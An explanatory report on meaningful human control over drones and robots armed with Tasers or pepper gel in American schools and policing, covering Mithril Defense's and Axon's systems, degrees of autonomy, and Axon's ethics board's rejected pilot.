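# Meaningful human control over autonomous non-lethal force in civilian spaces

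## What these systems are and what human control means

American companies and police forces are building drones and ground robots that carry less-lethal weapons, such as Tasers or pepper gel, which are meant to stop a person without killing them. The operator may be in another room or another state. Software already helps move these machines, and it could do more, up to choosing a person and firing. "Meaningful human control" is the usual name for the part of this work that a human must keep. The term developed around weapons of war, and people disagree about what it requires in a school corridor or a street.

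### From alarm to force

One such system is Campus Guardian Angel, sold by Mithril Defense, a company in Austin, Texas. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that at least nine schools in Florida, Georgia and Colorado will house the system's drones.

If a person with a gun walks into one of these schools, a teacher presses a panic button or taps a phone app, which alerts a control room in Austin. Staff check the alert, warn the police and plot a route through the building, as they did in exercises that The Texas Tribune's *Photos* (2026) documented. A pilot releases a drone from its storage box, and the drone connects to the surveillance system through the school's wifi, according to FindLaw. The pilots steer using the drone's camera and detailed maps of the school. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) reports that they aim to confront the attacker within 15 seconds.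 A closed door stops the drone until somebody opens it.

If a person with a gun is only walking down a corridor, the operators can try to persuade them to put the weapon down through a two-way radio on the drone. If the person is already shooting, the operators ram them with the drone or fire pepper gel without talking first, the company's director of tactical operations explained in Dawn's *Drones to fight school shooters* (2026). The Washington Times (2025) reported that only a sworn school district officer may authorise the force. As of May 2026, nobody had used the drones in a real school shooting (Blad, 2026), so this account describes drills and intentions.

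The sequence has seven steps: detect, locate, identify, decide, aim, fire and stop. In the school system, people do nearly all of the work, and co-founder Bill King says artificial intelligence does not operate the drones. Software could take over more of these steps, as it has in some military weapons. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) divides a weapon into four functions (trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility), and engineers can automate some and leave others to a person. A Samsung sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors but does not fire by itself. With precision-guided munitions, a person chooses the target, and the munition travels to it and triggers by itself.

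| Step | Who does it in the school system | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an attack | A teacher or administrator | Scan camera feeds for objects that look like guns |
| Locate the attacker | Control-room staff and pilots | Follow movement; steer along a mapped route |
| Identify the right person | People watching video | Match a person to a description |
| Decide on force | A sworn school district officer | Apply a rule that someone wrote beforehand |
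| Aim | The pilot | Keep a weapon pointed at a moving target |
| Fire | The pilot | Release the weapon once set conditions hold |
| Stop | The pilot | Cut a Taser's current after a set time |

Identification looks like the hardest step to hand over to a machine. Companies market video software that they say can pick out weapons, but Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that such software may miss tone of voice or facial expression and so misjudge the danger. People have trouble with an earlier step, locating the attacker. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that several teachers may press their buttons at once, and that by the time staff work out where the attacker is, he may be in another part of the building.

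### How the weapons work, and how they fail

A Taser fires small metal probes that trail wires back to the weapon. When two probes connect with the body, pulses of current make the muscles contract without coordination, and the person can no longer move voluntarily. Axon, the American company that makes the Taser, has proposed mounting one on drones and robots. Its *A New Era in Less-Lethal Technology* lists a maximum range of 45 feet (13.7 metres) and ten probes for the TASER 10. The first trigger pull fires one probe without current. The second fires another probe, which completes the circuit, and the user can fire more if a probe has missed.

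A Taser does nothing until two probes connect. Axon acknowledges in its launch announcement, *Axon Unveils TASER 10*, that ineffective Taser shots can end in lethal force. Even a good hit works only briefly. The main international reference on these weapons, *United Nations Human Rights Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2019), calls for an automatic cut-off, which manufacturers often set at five seconds or less, and advises against repeated or prolonged shocks. Officers are supposed to use those seconds to handcuff the person. If a drone arrives minutes before the police, no officer is there to do that, so its operator would have to choose between shocking the attacker again and letting the attacker get up.

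The shock can also injure people. Those who receive it cannot use their hands to break a fall. Heart disease and some drugs raise the risk of serious harm or death, and the probes may do more internal damage in children and slender adults. The risk to children matters in a school, where the attacker may be a student.

Pepper gel contains capsaicin, a plant compound that causes pain and irritation. The user aims it at the face so that it reaches the eyes, nose and mouth, and the effects usually pass within about three hours. Mithril's staff call their irritant JPX pepper gel. A hand-held launcher with a similar name, the JPX6, has a minimum safe distance of 1.5 metres and a range of about 7 metres, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2020). If the drone's launcher resembles it, the pilot has to keep a moving aircraft between those two distances from the target and hit the face from there. Amnesty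 International's *Pepper spray* (2024) cautions that spraying from too close risks eye injury or burns.

Unlike a Taser, the gel doesn't disable the muscles, so an attacker in pain may still be able to hold and fire a gun. Enclosed rooms are another problem. UN Human Rights advises against using chemical irritants in places with poor ventilation or no way out, because people can suffocate, and a classroom in lockdown comes close to that description.

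Accounts differ on what the school drones fire. Blad describes pepper balls and the Texas Tribune describes powdered bullets, while the report in Dawn describes gel and rules out any projectiles. The difference matters because UN Human Rights treats a spray as something to aim at the face, but advises against firing irritant projectiles at the head or face because the impact can kill.

The drone itself can also strike a person. It weighs about two pounds and, according to Campus Security Today (2026), reaches 60 miles per hour. At that speed it carries roughly 330 joules, nearly three times the energy of a baseball thrown at 90 miles per hour.

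Makers often call such weapons "non-lethal". UN Human Rights avoids the word because any weapon can kill, and "less-lethal" is more accurate.

### Degrees of autonomy

In remote operation, a person watching a video link decides whether to use force, however much of the flying and aiming software does. The school drones work this way. In supervised autonomy, the machine selects a person and uses force unless a human stops it in time. In autonomous force, the machine selects a person and uses force without any human decision about that particular use.

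If the operator hesitates, looks away or loses the video link, a remotely operated weapon does not fire, but a supervised autonomous weapon still can. The US Department of Defense therefore counts supervised weapons as autonomous. Its 2023 definition, quoted in Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator can override it.

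Two arrangements blur these lines. One is the standing instruction, an order given in advance to use force on anyone who fits a description, such as everyone holding a gun. A person wrote the order, but nobody decided to use force on the particular person the machine hits, so this is autonomous force. The other involves the controller, the software that moves the machine, aims the weapon and enables or blocks firing. The controller could mark someone on a screen, aim, and wait for the operator to press a button. This would formally count as remote operation, but the operator may not have decided anything.

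### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners first took up this problem in the early 2010s, when they began to argue over weapons of war that select their own targets. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, called for preserving meaningful human control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) traces the idea to three worries. Robots might be unable to tell soldiers from civilians or to weigh harm against military need; leaving a life-or-death choice to a machine might be wrong in itself; and there might be nobody who could fairly be blamed for a wrongful killing. The phrase won wide support, including from Denmark, but it came without a definition that a lawmaker could write into a rule or an engineer could build to.

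Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Their test, adapted from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, concerns how the system would respond if the facts were different. A system that checks for children near a target passes only if it would report children whenever they were present and would not report them when they were absent. A good record is not enough to pass. One image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but it did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

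A gun detector in a school could fail the same test even if it found every gun. Force is meant to stop an attack, but software that responds only to guns would treat a plain-clothes officer running towards the shots with a gun in hand the same as the attacker.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs, programs, deploys or operates the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this condition can fail to be met without bad intent. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine because they lack training.

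The school drones could separate knowledge from responsibility in much the same way. The pilot in Austin knows how the drone behaves indoors, but the sworn officer who authorises the force has to answer for it and may have seen the drone only in demonstrations. Training the officer thoroughly would solve this problem, as would making the pilot answerable too.

This account allows a system to track the reasons of its designers or of legislators instead of its operator's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that existing robots would fail the tracking condition if they attacked unsupervised in a disorderly environment, but they leave open that a highly autonomous weapon might one day meet both conditions. Other scholars, including Peter Asaro, insist that a human operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens.

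Asaro's reading seems better for police use of force, since the looser one could count a carefully drafted standing instruction as human control. In this stricter sense, meaningful human control means that a person decides on each use of force and answers for it. That person must understand the situation, have time to judge it and be able to stop the machine. Government delegations at UN talks in 2018 came close to this when they said an operator needs to know the weapon, be assured that it suits the surroundings, and have enough reliable information to decide consciously. Devitt (2021) quotes the passage in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Human Rights Watch would add limits on the area, duration and types of target.

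The US military uses the word "judgment" instead of "control". A 2012 Department of Defense directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Firlej and Taeihagh explain that American officials found "control" misleading and too restrictive because it suggests a tool that depends on constant human input. The US delegation to the UN talks gave the example of an operator who has control but exercises hardly any judgment, reflexively pressing a button to approve every strike that the weapon recommends.

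Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use almost the same example to show that the human needs real information and real options. The American officials instead conclude from theirs that judgment can be built into the automation itself, so that much of the control depends on design and testing. The directive still gives the operator a role during an attack. If the weapon cannot carry out the attack as the operator intended, it must break off or seek further human input.

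More recently, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) proposed replacing "control" with "command" in *Meaningful Human Command*. They argue that "control" assumes a machine with little autonomy and a human who micromanages it. They would rather have the human act as a military commander does, stating the purpose, setting the acceptable risk and trusting subordinates with the rest. Devitt's 2023 chapter had already suggested "advance control directives" for weapons, modelled on the documents in which patients record what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. The UN expert group has settled on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which includes both older terms.

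The case for command is strongest where events move too fast for people to react, as when a ship must stop an incoming missile. In a school, command would amount to a standing instruction. A commander can trust a soldier partly because the soldier may notice that an order does not fit the situation. A drone's software would need the same ability, for instance to tell the student who brought the gun from the student who has just wrestled it away.

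### What changes among civilians

Most of this vocabulary is meant for the battlefield, and so are the rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Regulating Use of Mobile Sentry Devices by U.S. Customs and Border Protection* found that the most relevant American regulation that might cover robots on border patrol was that same military directive.

In war, a soldier may attack people because they are enemy combatants, but whether police may lawfully use force against a person depends on what that person is doing at that moment. A correct identification of a suspect as armed is out of date once the suspect drops the gun. Amnesty International's rule for pepper spray is that its use must stop as soon as the person complies, so deciding when to stop takes as much judgment as deciding when to start.

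Civilian spaces are full of bystanders, and in a school most of them are children. UN Human Rights tells police never to direct force at bystanders and to minimize any incidental effect on them. The Washington Times reported that Campus Guardian Angel's insurance covers up to $5 million for each bystander injury from a flash grenade or pepper round, so the company evidently considers such injuries possible.

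Police also have a duty to protect the suspect's life. International standards make lethal force a last resort, require officers to seek a peaceful resolution where possible, and entitle an injured suspect to the same medical help as anyone else. Distance makes a peaceful resolution harder to achieve. UN Human Rights gives this as a reason for special limits on remote force in policing, and asks for "an appropriate measure of human control" in every case. A person who ignores an order may be deaf, may not speak the language or may be mentally ill. Human Rights Watch observes that people may also not know how to behave in front of a machine, and that software might mistake their fear for a threat. The radio on the school drone partly addresses this concern, but the company says its operators would not stop to talk once shooting had begun.

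People hold three positions on how to constrain these machines. Some would deploy them now, because a drone already inside the building can reach an attacker before the police do. Others would permit them only in narrow circumstances and under strict safeguards, with a person deciding on each use of force. A third group would ban armed police drones and robots altogether, even when a person operates them.

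## The case for drones that can stop an attacker in seconds

People who want to deploy armed drones now argue mainly that the drones can reach an attacker sooner than police can. Justin Marston, the chief executive of Mithril Defense, told The Washington Post that the first 120 seconds of a school shooting are "incredibly critical, because that's when most of the shooting happens". The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the report, as *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026). Marston told Blad that police typically take minutes to arrive. If Marston is right about both, the attacker has shot most of the victims before outside officers reach the building, and only something already inside can help them. The two-minute figure comes from a man who sells the drones, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact number. A drone could save lives whenever it reaches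 an attacker who is still shooting well before police can.

A drone also risks no officer's life. In May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. Police thought it too dangerous to enter the classroom and waited down the hall for 70 minutes, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*. A drone pilot faces no such danger and can send another drone if the gunman shoots one down.

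Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, thinks armed drones are better than the alternatives. In *How non-lethal armed drones can help address school shootings* (2022), he wrote that gun laws get stuck in politics and that arming teachers makes little sense when police officers struggle to use their guns under stress after years of training. The remaining alternative is "another person with a gun", as he put it in Police Magazine's *Axon Developing TASER Drone for Active Shooter Response* (2022). He considers a remotely operated drone much safer than sending an armed human into a volatile situation. A Taser can kill, but someone an operator shocks by mistake will usually survive, while a mistaken shooting by an officer is often fatal.

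Axon has extended this last point to ordinary policing. Using The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings, the company estimated that officers could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of cases. It estimated that drones and a longer-range hand-held Taser together could have avoided up to 72% of the deaths. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that Axon did not share information about the analysis when asked. Without that information, outsiders can't check the assumption that a drone would have reached the scene in time.

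Smith and Marston both compare their drones to fire sprinklers. Marston told Blad that he wouldn't send his children to a school that had fire drills and extinguishers but no sprinklers. The comparison fairly answers the objection that almost no school will ever need the drones, since few schools need their sprinklers either. It is weaker on safety, because a sprinkler does little harm by wetting everyone underneath it, while a drone has to find one person in a crowd and hurt only that person.

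### Axon's plan for schools

Axon announced its Taser drone on 2 June 2022, less than ten days after the Uvalde shooting. Smith told the Associated Press that he was "catastrophically disappointed" in the response to the shooting and felt compelled to make the idea public (reposted in Eponymous Pickle, 2022).

*The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022) describes drones that would wait in school ceilings, inside housings similar to smoke detectors. Axon would rely on the building's security cameras to find an attacker. It had partnered with Fusus, whose software lets schools and businesses share camera feeds with the police, and each camera's owner would choose when to share. Fusus's chief executive, Chris Lindenau, said that people and AI monitoring these cameras, together with panic buttons, could identify a threat before anyone fired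 a shot.

A teacher would press a panic button. Smith says "a human operator gives the go signal", and the drone would then start its rotors, fly out and help the operator identify the attacker. The operator could give orders through a loudspeaker and fire up to four Taser darts. A single shock takes two darts, so four leave little room for misses. If the darts failed, the operator could ram the attacker with the drone.

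Axon's engineers were developing targeting software to help the operator aim. The company promised that an authorised human would make every decision to use force and would accept legal and moral responsibility for it. Smith wanted this person to be a highly trained law enforcement official, and he wanted an oversight committee to review a recording of every use. Axon (2022) said the aim was to detect and stop mass shootings in less than 60 seconds. It expected a working prototype in 2023 and a finished system in 2024.

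Smith also argued for the drones on cost. In a Reddit Q&A, he estimated that 50 to 100 drones would cost as much as one armed security guard, according to *Ethics Team Scuttles Taser Drone*. He thought the whole system could cost no more than a building's fire suppression equipment.

His 2019 book, *The End of Killing*, describes a faster version, set in a daycare centre. Software listens for gunshots, works out their direction and drops a drone from its mount within a second. The drone's camera picks out the muzzle flashes, and police remotely fire the drone's Taser. All this could happen within two seconds of the first shot, which would leave the police almost no time to do more than approve what the software had found.

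### From a paused project to the Skydio deal

A few weeks before the announcement, Axon's ethics board had advised against even a smaller police trial. Nine board members resigned in response to the announcement, and Smith paused the project within days. He told Police Magazine that the delivery date described what was possible and was "not an actual launch timeline".

In January 2023 Smith promoted drones again at TaserCon, a company conference in Las Vegas, where he demonstrated new drone technology and announced partnerships with several drone makers. Axon told The Record that Taser drones in schools were an idea and a long way from being a product. That April, the company said it saw opportunities to put less-lethal weapons on robots "on a longer time horizon". In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which could already disorient people with a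 bang as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. An Axon spokesperson told The Markup that the company had no Taser drone for sale and was still working out where one would be most useful.

By October 2025 the plan gave software a larger role. In an interview summarised in TBPN's *Axon president Josh Isner on AI-powered policing* (2025), Isner described drones that sit on school rooftops, fly themselves to an attacker and use targeting software to engage before the first officers arrive. A police department would keep the authority to decide when to use force. In the 2022 version, a person flew the drone and software only helped with aiming.

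The officer might therefore join only at the end, when the drone is already pointing a weapon at someone. Isner also wants to automate the beginning of the process. Axon had just paid $630 million for Prepared, which makes software for emergency call centres, and hopes to use data from a call to launch a drone before a human dispatcher has decided anything. If Axon combined the two plans, the first human decision after the emergency call could be whether to fire.

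Axon has not shipped such a system. According to Barchart, Isner told an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen in June 2026 that the company was still exploring Taser drones, first for SWAT teams and eventually for mass shootings, and that significant work remained. Schools were the focus of the 2022 announcement but are now a later goal.

In November 2026 Axon said it would invest $1.2 billion in Skydio, an American drone maker. The deal makes Axon the only distributor of Skydio drones to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026). Page (2026) reported in *Axon invests $1.2B in Skydio after companies reject acquisition* that the companies had rejected an outright acquisition. Police use these drones as "first responders", which fly to an emergency and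 send back video. Axon says that agencies using the system have cut response times for priority calls by as much as 65%, according to Roebuck (2026) in *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*. That figure is the best case, and getting a camera to the scene sooner does not by itself stop an attacker.

It is unclear whether Skydio permits weapons on its drones. If it does, the deal gives Axon a large supply of aircraft that could carry a Taser. If not, Axon would need another aircraft, perhaps one of Sky-Hero's.

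### Mithril's drones in schools

Mithril Defense's drones have human pilots and no Taser, and they reached schools before Axon's did. Marston says the Uvalde shooting inspired the project. He had learned how Russian and Ukrainian forces attack each other with cheap drones, and thought a less-lethal version might have saved lives in Uvalde.

In late 2025, a 12-member team in Austin controlled the drones and monitored them around the clock, according to The Washington Times. Marston told Blad that the team includes five pilots from competitive drone racing, along with experienced emergency dispatchers and former SWAT officers.

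The Washington Times reported in 2025 that if an attacker refuses an order to drop the gun, the pilots escalate from sirens to pepper rounds, flash-bang grenades and finally ramming. The Inquirer's list from July 2026 includes strobe lights and pepper gel but no grenades. The company is already considering uses beyond stopping gunmen. Marston says the drones would not be used to break up a schoolyard fight but could be used if one of the students pulled a knife.

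Mithril aims to respond within 5 seconds of the school's call, confront the attacker within 15 and "degrade or incapacitate" them within 50. Von Quednow (2026), in *Drones are the latest buzzy tech aimed at stopping a school shooting*, gives about a minute for the last step.

These times run from the call, while Marston's two minutes presumably run from the first shot. If a teacher needed 20 seconds to recognise the noise and press the button, the drone would confront the attacker 35 seconds into the shooting and stop the attacker at 70 seconds, with 50 of the 120 seconds left. That could still save many people. If the staff needed another 30 seconds to work out where the attacker was, only 20 seconds would remain. A short delay at the start can therefore use up most of the benefit, and flying faster would recover little of the lost time.

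Published figures for the ramming drone's speed and weight differ. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026) gives a top speed of 50 miles per hour, the Inquirer gives 60, and the Washington Times gives 70. The Washington Times also gives a weight of four to six pounds, while Campus Security Today reported two. A six-pound drone at 70 miles per hour would carry about 1,300 joules, four times as much energy as a two-pound drone at 60. The company may have changed the design, but the heavier drone would be far more dangerous if it hit someone's head, so schools should find out which one they are getting.

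### The state pilots

Florida was the first state to fund and test drones inside schools as a defence against shooters, according to *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* (LaGrone, 2026). Governor Ron DeSantis approved $557,000 in June 2025 for a trial due to start that autumn, but it started late. Deltona High School, north of Orlando, was the first to install the system, at the end of the school year. It planned to have 39 drones for about 1,700 students. The other two schools in the trial are Boyd H. Anderson High School, near Fort Lauderdale, and Godby High School in Tallahassee.

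In the summer of 2026, Florida approved another $564,000 to keep the system for the following school year. The Deltona drones were still unused, so state officials had very little experience with the system when they made that decision.

Georgia's legislature approved about $500,000 for a trial of the drones in five schools. Matt Dubnik, the state representative who chairs the House subcommittee on education spending, said the drones could protect schools that have no police officer on campus. The trial will include schools with and without an officer, which could allow a useful comparison. But if only a sworn district officer may authorise force, then at a school without one, an officer outside the building would have to authorise it within seconds. The obvious shortcut would be a standing instruction that authorises force in advance.

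In Colorado, John Adams Academy, a new charter school south of Denver, is paying for its drones with private money. The Center Square's *Colorado school has pepper spray drones for mass shooting response* put the cost at roughly $200,000. Schools elsewhere are more hesitant. The district in Boerne, Texas, has hosted tests but has not signed a contract. Parents in the Spring Branch district, also in Texas, formed a committee to raise $500,000 for a trial at two campuses, but the district had made no commitment, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas company pitches drone response to school shootings* (2026). Federal money could follow, since the House Appropriations Committee said in May 2026 that the Justice Department should let schools spend certain safety grants on American-made "non-lethal drone systems".

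The system may not be as cheap as its supporters suggest. Marguerite Roza, an education finance professor at Georgetown University, estimated for The Washington Times that it costs about $20 per student per year, against an average of $220 for a full-time security officer. A company spokesperson later told The Texas Tribune that it costs about $8 per student per month, or $96 a year. Florida's first grant works out at about $186,000 per school, or $109 per student at a school the size of Deltona. An officer's salary doesn't rise with enrolment, so an officer at a large school costs less per student than the average. The drones may still be cheaper than an officer, who also does other work all year, but probably not by a factor of ten.

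Critics would spend the money elsewhere. Jaclyn Corin, who survived the 2018 shooting in Parkland, Florida, and now runs the student-led group March for Our Lives, prefers policies that prevent gun violence. Michael Dorn, the school safety consultant, would first ask schools whether they had done everything more likely to prevent deaths, and he worries that drones distract from basics such as well-practised lockdowns. Marston agrees that schools need officers, training and violence prevention, and sees the drones as an addition. But school budgets are limited, so the drones will often compete with those measures for money.

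Florida will count violent incidents at the schools, measure response times to threats, and ask parents, students and staff whether they feel safer. The response times could be informative, especially if they come from unannounced drills. The incident count will be much less informative. Education Week counted 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths nationwide between January and late May 2026, so an attack at any of the three schools in a given year is very unlikely. Most of the violence that Florida records will probably be fights, which Marston says the drones are not for. The survey will measure only how safe people feel, and they can feel safer with a system that would not work.

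### What the simulations leave open

As of July 2026, Mithril had tested the drones only in simulations. In October, *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) still described the 15 seconds as the company's goal. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of the drones confronting a real attacker or injuring anyone, or of results from Florida's review.

The company had given 25 demonstrations by March 2026. At one in January, held at Champion High School in Boerne during winter break, pilots flew drones through the corridors at up to 50 miles per hour, delivered medical supplies to actors playing the injured, and confronted a pretend attacker, who surrendered. At the company's headquarters, a drone knocked over a boxing dummy. The demonstrations show that skilled pilots can fly fast indoors and hit a target, but they are weak evidence of how the drones would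 perform in a building full of running students or against an attacker who shoots back.

Kenneth Trump, who runs the consultancy National School Safety and Security Services, complains that promotional videos typically show an easily recognised attacker in an otherwise empty hallway. He wants independent testing and peer-reviewed research before schools buy anything. Research on outcomes in real attacks may take many years, because attacks on any given school are rare. It would be more practical to demand realistic drills run by someone other than the manufacturer.

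Doors are the most concrete problem. School shooters often barricade themselves in classrooms, and schools close their doors during a lockdown. *Flying Taser Drones at Schools is a Terrible Idea* (Nelson, 2022) summarises a Washington Post report that Axon's drones would have flown into locked classrooms through special vents. Barry Friedman, a law professor who chaired Axon's ethics board, remembers the company offering to cut holes in all the doors. An attacker could also shoot through a hole large enough for a drone, unless it was covered. Keeping a drone in every classroom, like the one in the daycare centre in Smith's book, would avoid the problem but require many more drones.

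Both companies cite Uvalde as the reason for their drones. Laura Carno, who trains teachers to use firearms in an emergency, points out that the gunman there was behind a locked door. Mithril's drone has a lance for breaking windows, but the lance doesn't work on glass coated with ballistic film, so a school that has protected its windows this way has also shut the drones out. A drone seems better suited to an attacker in a corridor.

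Body armour is mainly a problem for Axon. Attackers often wear it, and Taser probes can't penetrate it and sometimes fail even against ordinary clothing. Smith's fallback was to ram the attacker, which he said would "physically distract" them. Mithril's drones mostly avoid this problem because pepper gel, strobe lights and ramming don't have to get through a vest, but a distracted attacker may still shoot. Carno considers the drones better than nothing but no replacement for armed responders, and compares them to throwing staplers and chairs.

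Bill King, Mithril's co-founder, said in The Droning Company's *Drones May Stop School Shootings* (2025) that the aim is to get the attacker "doing anything except shooting children". This is less demanding than stopping the attacker outright, and it is a reasonable goal if an officer is about to arrive. If the nearest officer is ten minutes away, the pilots would have to keep the attacker distracted for the full ten minutes.

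The drones might also attack the wrong person. Curtis Lavarello, who leads a school security consultancy, fears that a pilot might go after a fleeing student or mistake a police officer for the attacker, especially after a false alarm. Kenneth Trump adds that a pilot might mistakenly target staff members trying to stop the attack, and warns that pepper spray rarely affects only one person. The spray could reach students with respiratory conditions.

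Mithril replies that its team and the police can talk directly to the teachers who raised the alarm, and that its pilots train with former special forces soldiers and hostage rescue experts. It also claims the drones are safer than a school police officer with a loaded gun. Axon replied in 2022 that trained police would make the decisions and that a committee would review the recordings, though a review can only help after the event.

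Mithril's best reply is the comparison with a loaded gun, since being sprayed with pepper gel is much better than being shot. But the comparison applies only if the drone takes the place of an officer's shot. In a school with no officer, a student whom the pilot sprays by mistake would otherwise have faced no police weapon in those first minutes. The mistake could also lead indirectly to deaths, if the drone disables an officer or teacher who was about to stop the attack.

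## The case for a limited pilot, and why Axon's ethics board rejected it

An armed police drone is easiest to justify when police use it instead of a gun, and Axon's ethics board spent more than a year considering that use. Axon had created the board in 2018 to advise it on policing technology that uses AI, and by 2022 its twelve members included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. In 2021 the company told them about Project ION, a Taser module that police could attach to a drone or robot and fire remotely. The members designed a pilot with what they considered ideal safeguards, then voted against running it.

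Nine board members later explained the rejection in *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), written with staff of the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that had helped run the board. The paper sets out the arguments on both sides without saying who made which. All nine had resigned in protest by then, so their account of the quarrel with Axon is not neutral, though at least one of them had voted for the pilot.

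### A Taser in place of a gun

Several members thought police should not use such a drone to control protests or patrol the border, and the board set those uses aside. With Axon's agreement, it studied one situation, in which an officer faces an armed person and cannot safely get close enough to use a hand-held Taser. The Taser 7 had a maximum range of 25 feet, and officers usually needed to be closer to hit reliably. By a police rule of thumb, an average person can sprint 21 feet in 1.5 seconds, so an officer who fires a Taser at somebody with a knife has almost no time to recover from a miss. Officers may therefore draw a gun instead. With a drone, they could stay behind cover and still use a Taser.

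All twelve members took this benefit seriously. Barry Friedman, the board's chair, told The Record that the police members described cases in which officers had shot someone whom a weapon like this might have saved.

Hand-held Tasers have improved since then, and the longer range of the TASER 10 removes part of the need for a drone. According to The Markup, Axon thinks a longer-range hand-held Taser alone could prevent around 40% of fatal police shootings. Drones would account for only the remaining 32 percentage points of the company's combined estimate of 72%. With about a thousand fatal shootings a year, drones would still save about 300 lives annually if Axon's unpublished analysis is right.

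### The safeguards

The members designed the pilot first and voted afterwards, so that they would be judging the best version they could devise.

The first requirement was that a human decide separately each time whether to fire, which ruled out autonomous force. Standing instructions, such as an order to fire on every suspect holding a firearm, were also prohibited.

A firing lock-out would keep the Taser disabled until a supervisor confirmed that its use complied with the department's policy. If the policy allowed the drone only against armed people, for instance, the supervisor would have to confirm that the suspect was armed. This would protect against an operator who is angry, hasty or mistaken. But it would also take time, and a supervisor who sees only the operator's video could easily repeat the operator's mistake.

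The operator had to be at the scene, because a camera shows only part of what is happening there. The operator also needed a direct view of both the drone and the suspect before firing, unless this would endanger an officer. That exception could have applied often, since the whole pilot concerned situations where getting close was dangerous. The requirement to be at the scene had no exception, so it would exclude Mithril's school drones, whose pilots sit in Austin, and probably Axon's own later plan for schools.

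Before a department could fly the drones, elected lawmakers would also have had to authorise them, so that a police chief could not introduce them without public debate. One member thought an internal policy would be enough, but the other eleven wanted the vote. The department would also have had to adopt a policy prohibiting every use it did not expressly permit, to stop their use from spreading gradually from armed suspects to lesser problems. Officers would have had to try to calm the situation before using force, unless the suspect was an imminent threat to others.

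The board said any software that helped aim the Taser needed a public, independent audit for racial and other bias. It also asked for high accuracy in different weather and safeguards against misfires and hacking. It declined to set exact benchmarks, including a limit on errors.

The drone would record video of the whole incident, even if nobody fired the Taser. A supervisor or an independent body would investigate each use and publish a report, and redacted footage would go on a public website after a reasonable delay. People outside the police could then look for misuse without relying on the department's account. If a state's law prohibited such a website, Axon was not supposed to sell the product there.

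Finally, Axon would vet its customers and disable the device of any customer that misused it. One idea was to sell the drone as a service so that the company could cut off access. This would have been a considerable change for Axon. In the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), board members recalled that the company had at first told them it could not dictate how customers used its products or feasibly patrol misuse. To enforce this safeguard, Axon would have had to do both, and to take a product away from paying police departments.

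### The four who voted for a pilot

The board voted in May 2022, at a meeting that Friedman called "easily our most fraught ever". Four members wanted the pilot to go ahead in a few cities. US police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year, and these members thought a remote Taser could reduce that number significantly. They took the ethical problems seriously but believed the safeguards dealt with them well enough. The requirement that elected lawmakers approve the drones was particularly important to some of them.

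Some members also saw an advantage in Axon going first. A company with its market power could set a high standard, and the public might then expect the same safeguards from everyone else.

A pilot would also have produced evidence. Axon had paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce police force overall, but the few informative studies had conflicting results, and none involved a drone. A pilot that recorded every flight, including those where nobody fired, would have been one of the better ways to learn whether officers used the drone in place of their guns or in addition to them.

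### Why eight voted against it

The majority agreed that the drone might save lives and that Axon was willing to include safeguards, but they doubted that the safeguards would hold up in American police departments as they now operate.

Many of the safeguards were policies, which work only if somebody enforces them. Police use of ordinary Tasers gave the majority reason to worry. Departments commonly have rules for Tasers, but Max Isaacs, a lawyer at the Policing Project, told The Record that the centre had gathered evidence of police using them on schoolchildren, elderly people and people in handcuffs. In 2017 a Cincinnati officer twice used a Taser on a 14-year-old boy who had run away during an inquiry into a stolen car. The boy, who had nothing to do with the car, fell and broke his collarbone. His family sued, and the case ended in a settlement with no admission of wrongdoing. Officers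 rarely pay damages themselves, because the law often shields them from lawsuits and their employers usually cover the cost.

Police departments also vary greatly. The United States has some 18,000 agencies, ranging in size from a handful of officers to many thousands. The board had designed the pilot for an ideal department. Success there would be little evidence of how a badly run department would use the same drone, but Axon would then have a working product to sell to both.

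Vetting customers would help only to a point, because Axon can examine a department but not everyone it will later hire. Friedman and colleagues cite a study by Ben Grunwald and John Rappaport, who found that in any given year just under 1,100 police officers working in Florida had previously been fired by an agency.

The majority also worried that if Axon made armed drones respectable, other companies might sell versions without a lock-out or public video, and Axon might then weaken its own safeguards to keep its customers. It was also concerned that governments with poor human rights records could copy the design. Some members feared more generally that spending on expensive weapons would crowd out alternatives to sending the police, which might work better for people in a mental health crisis.

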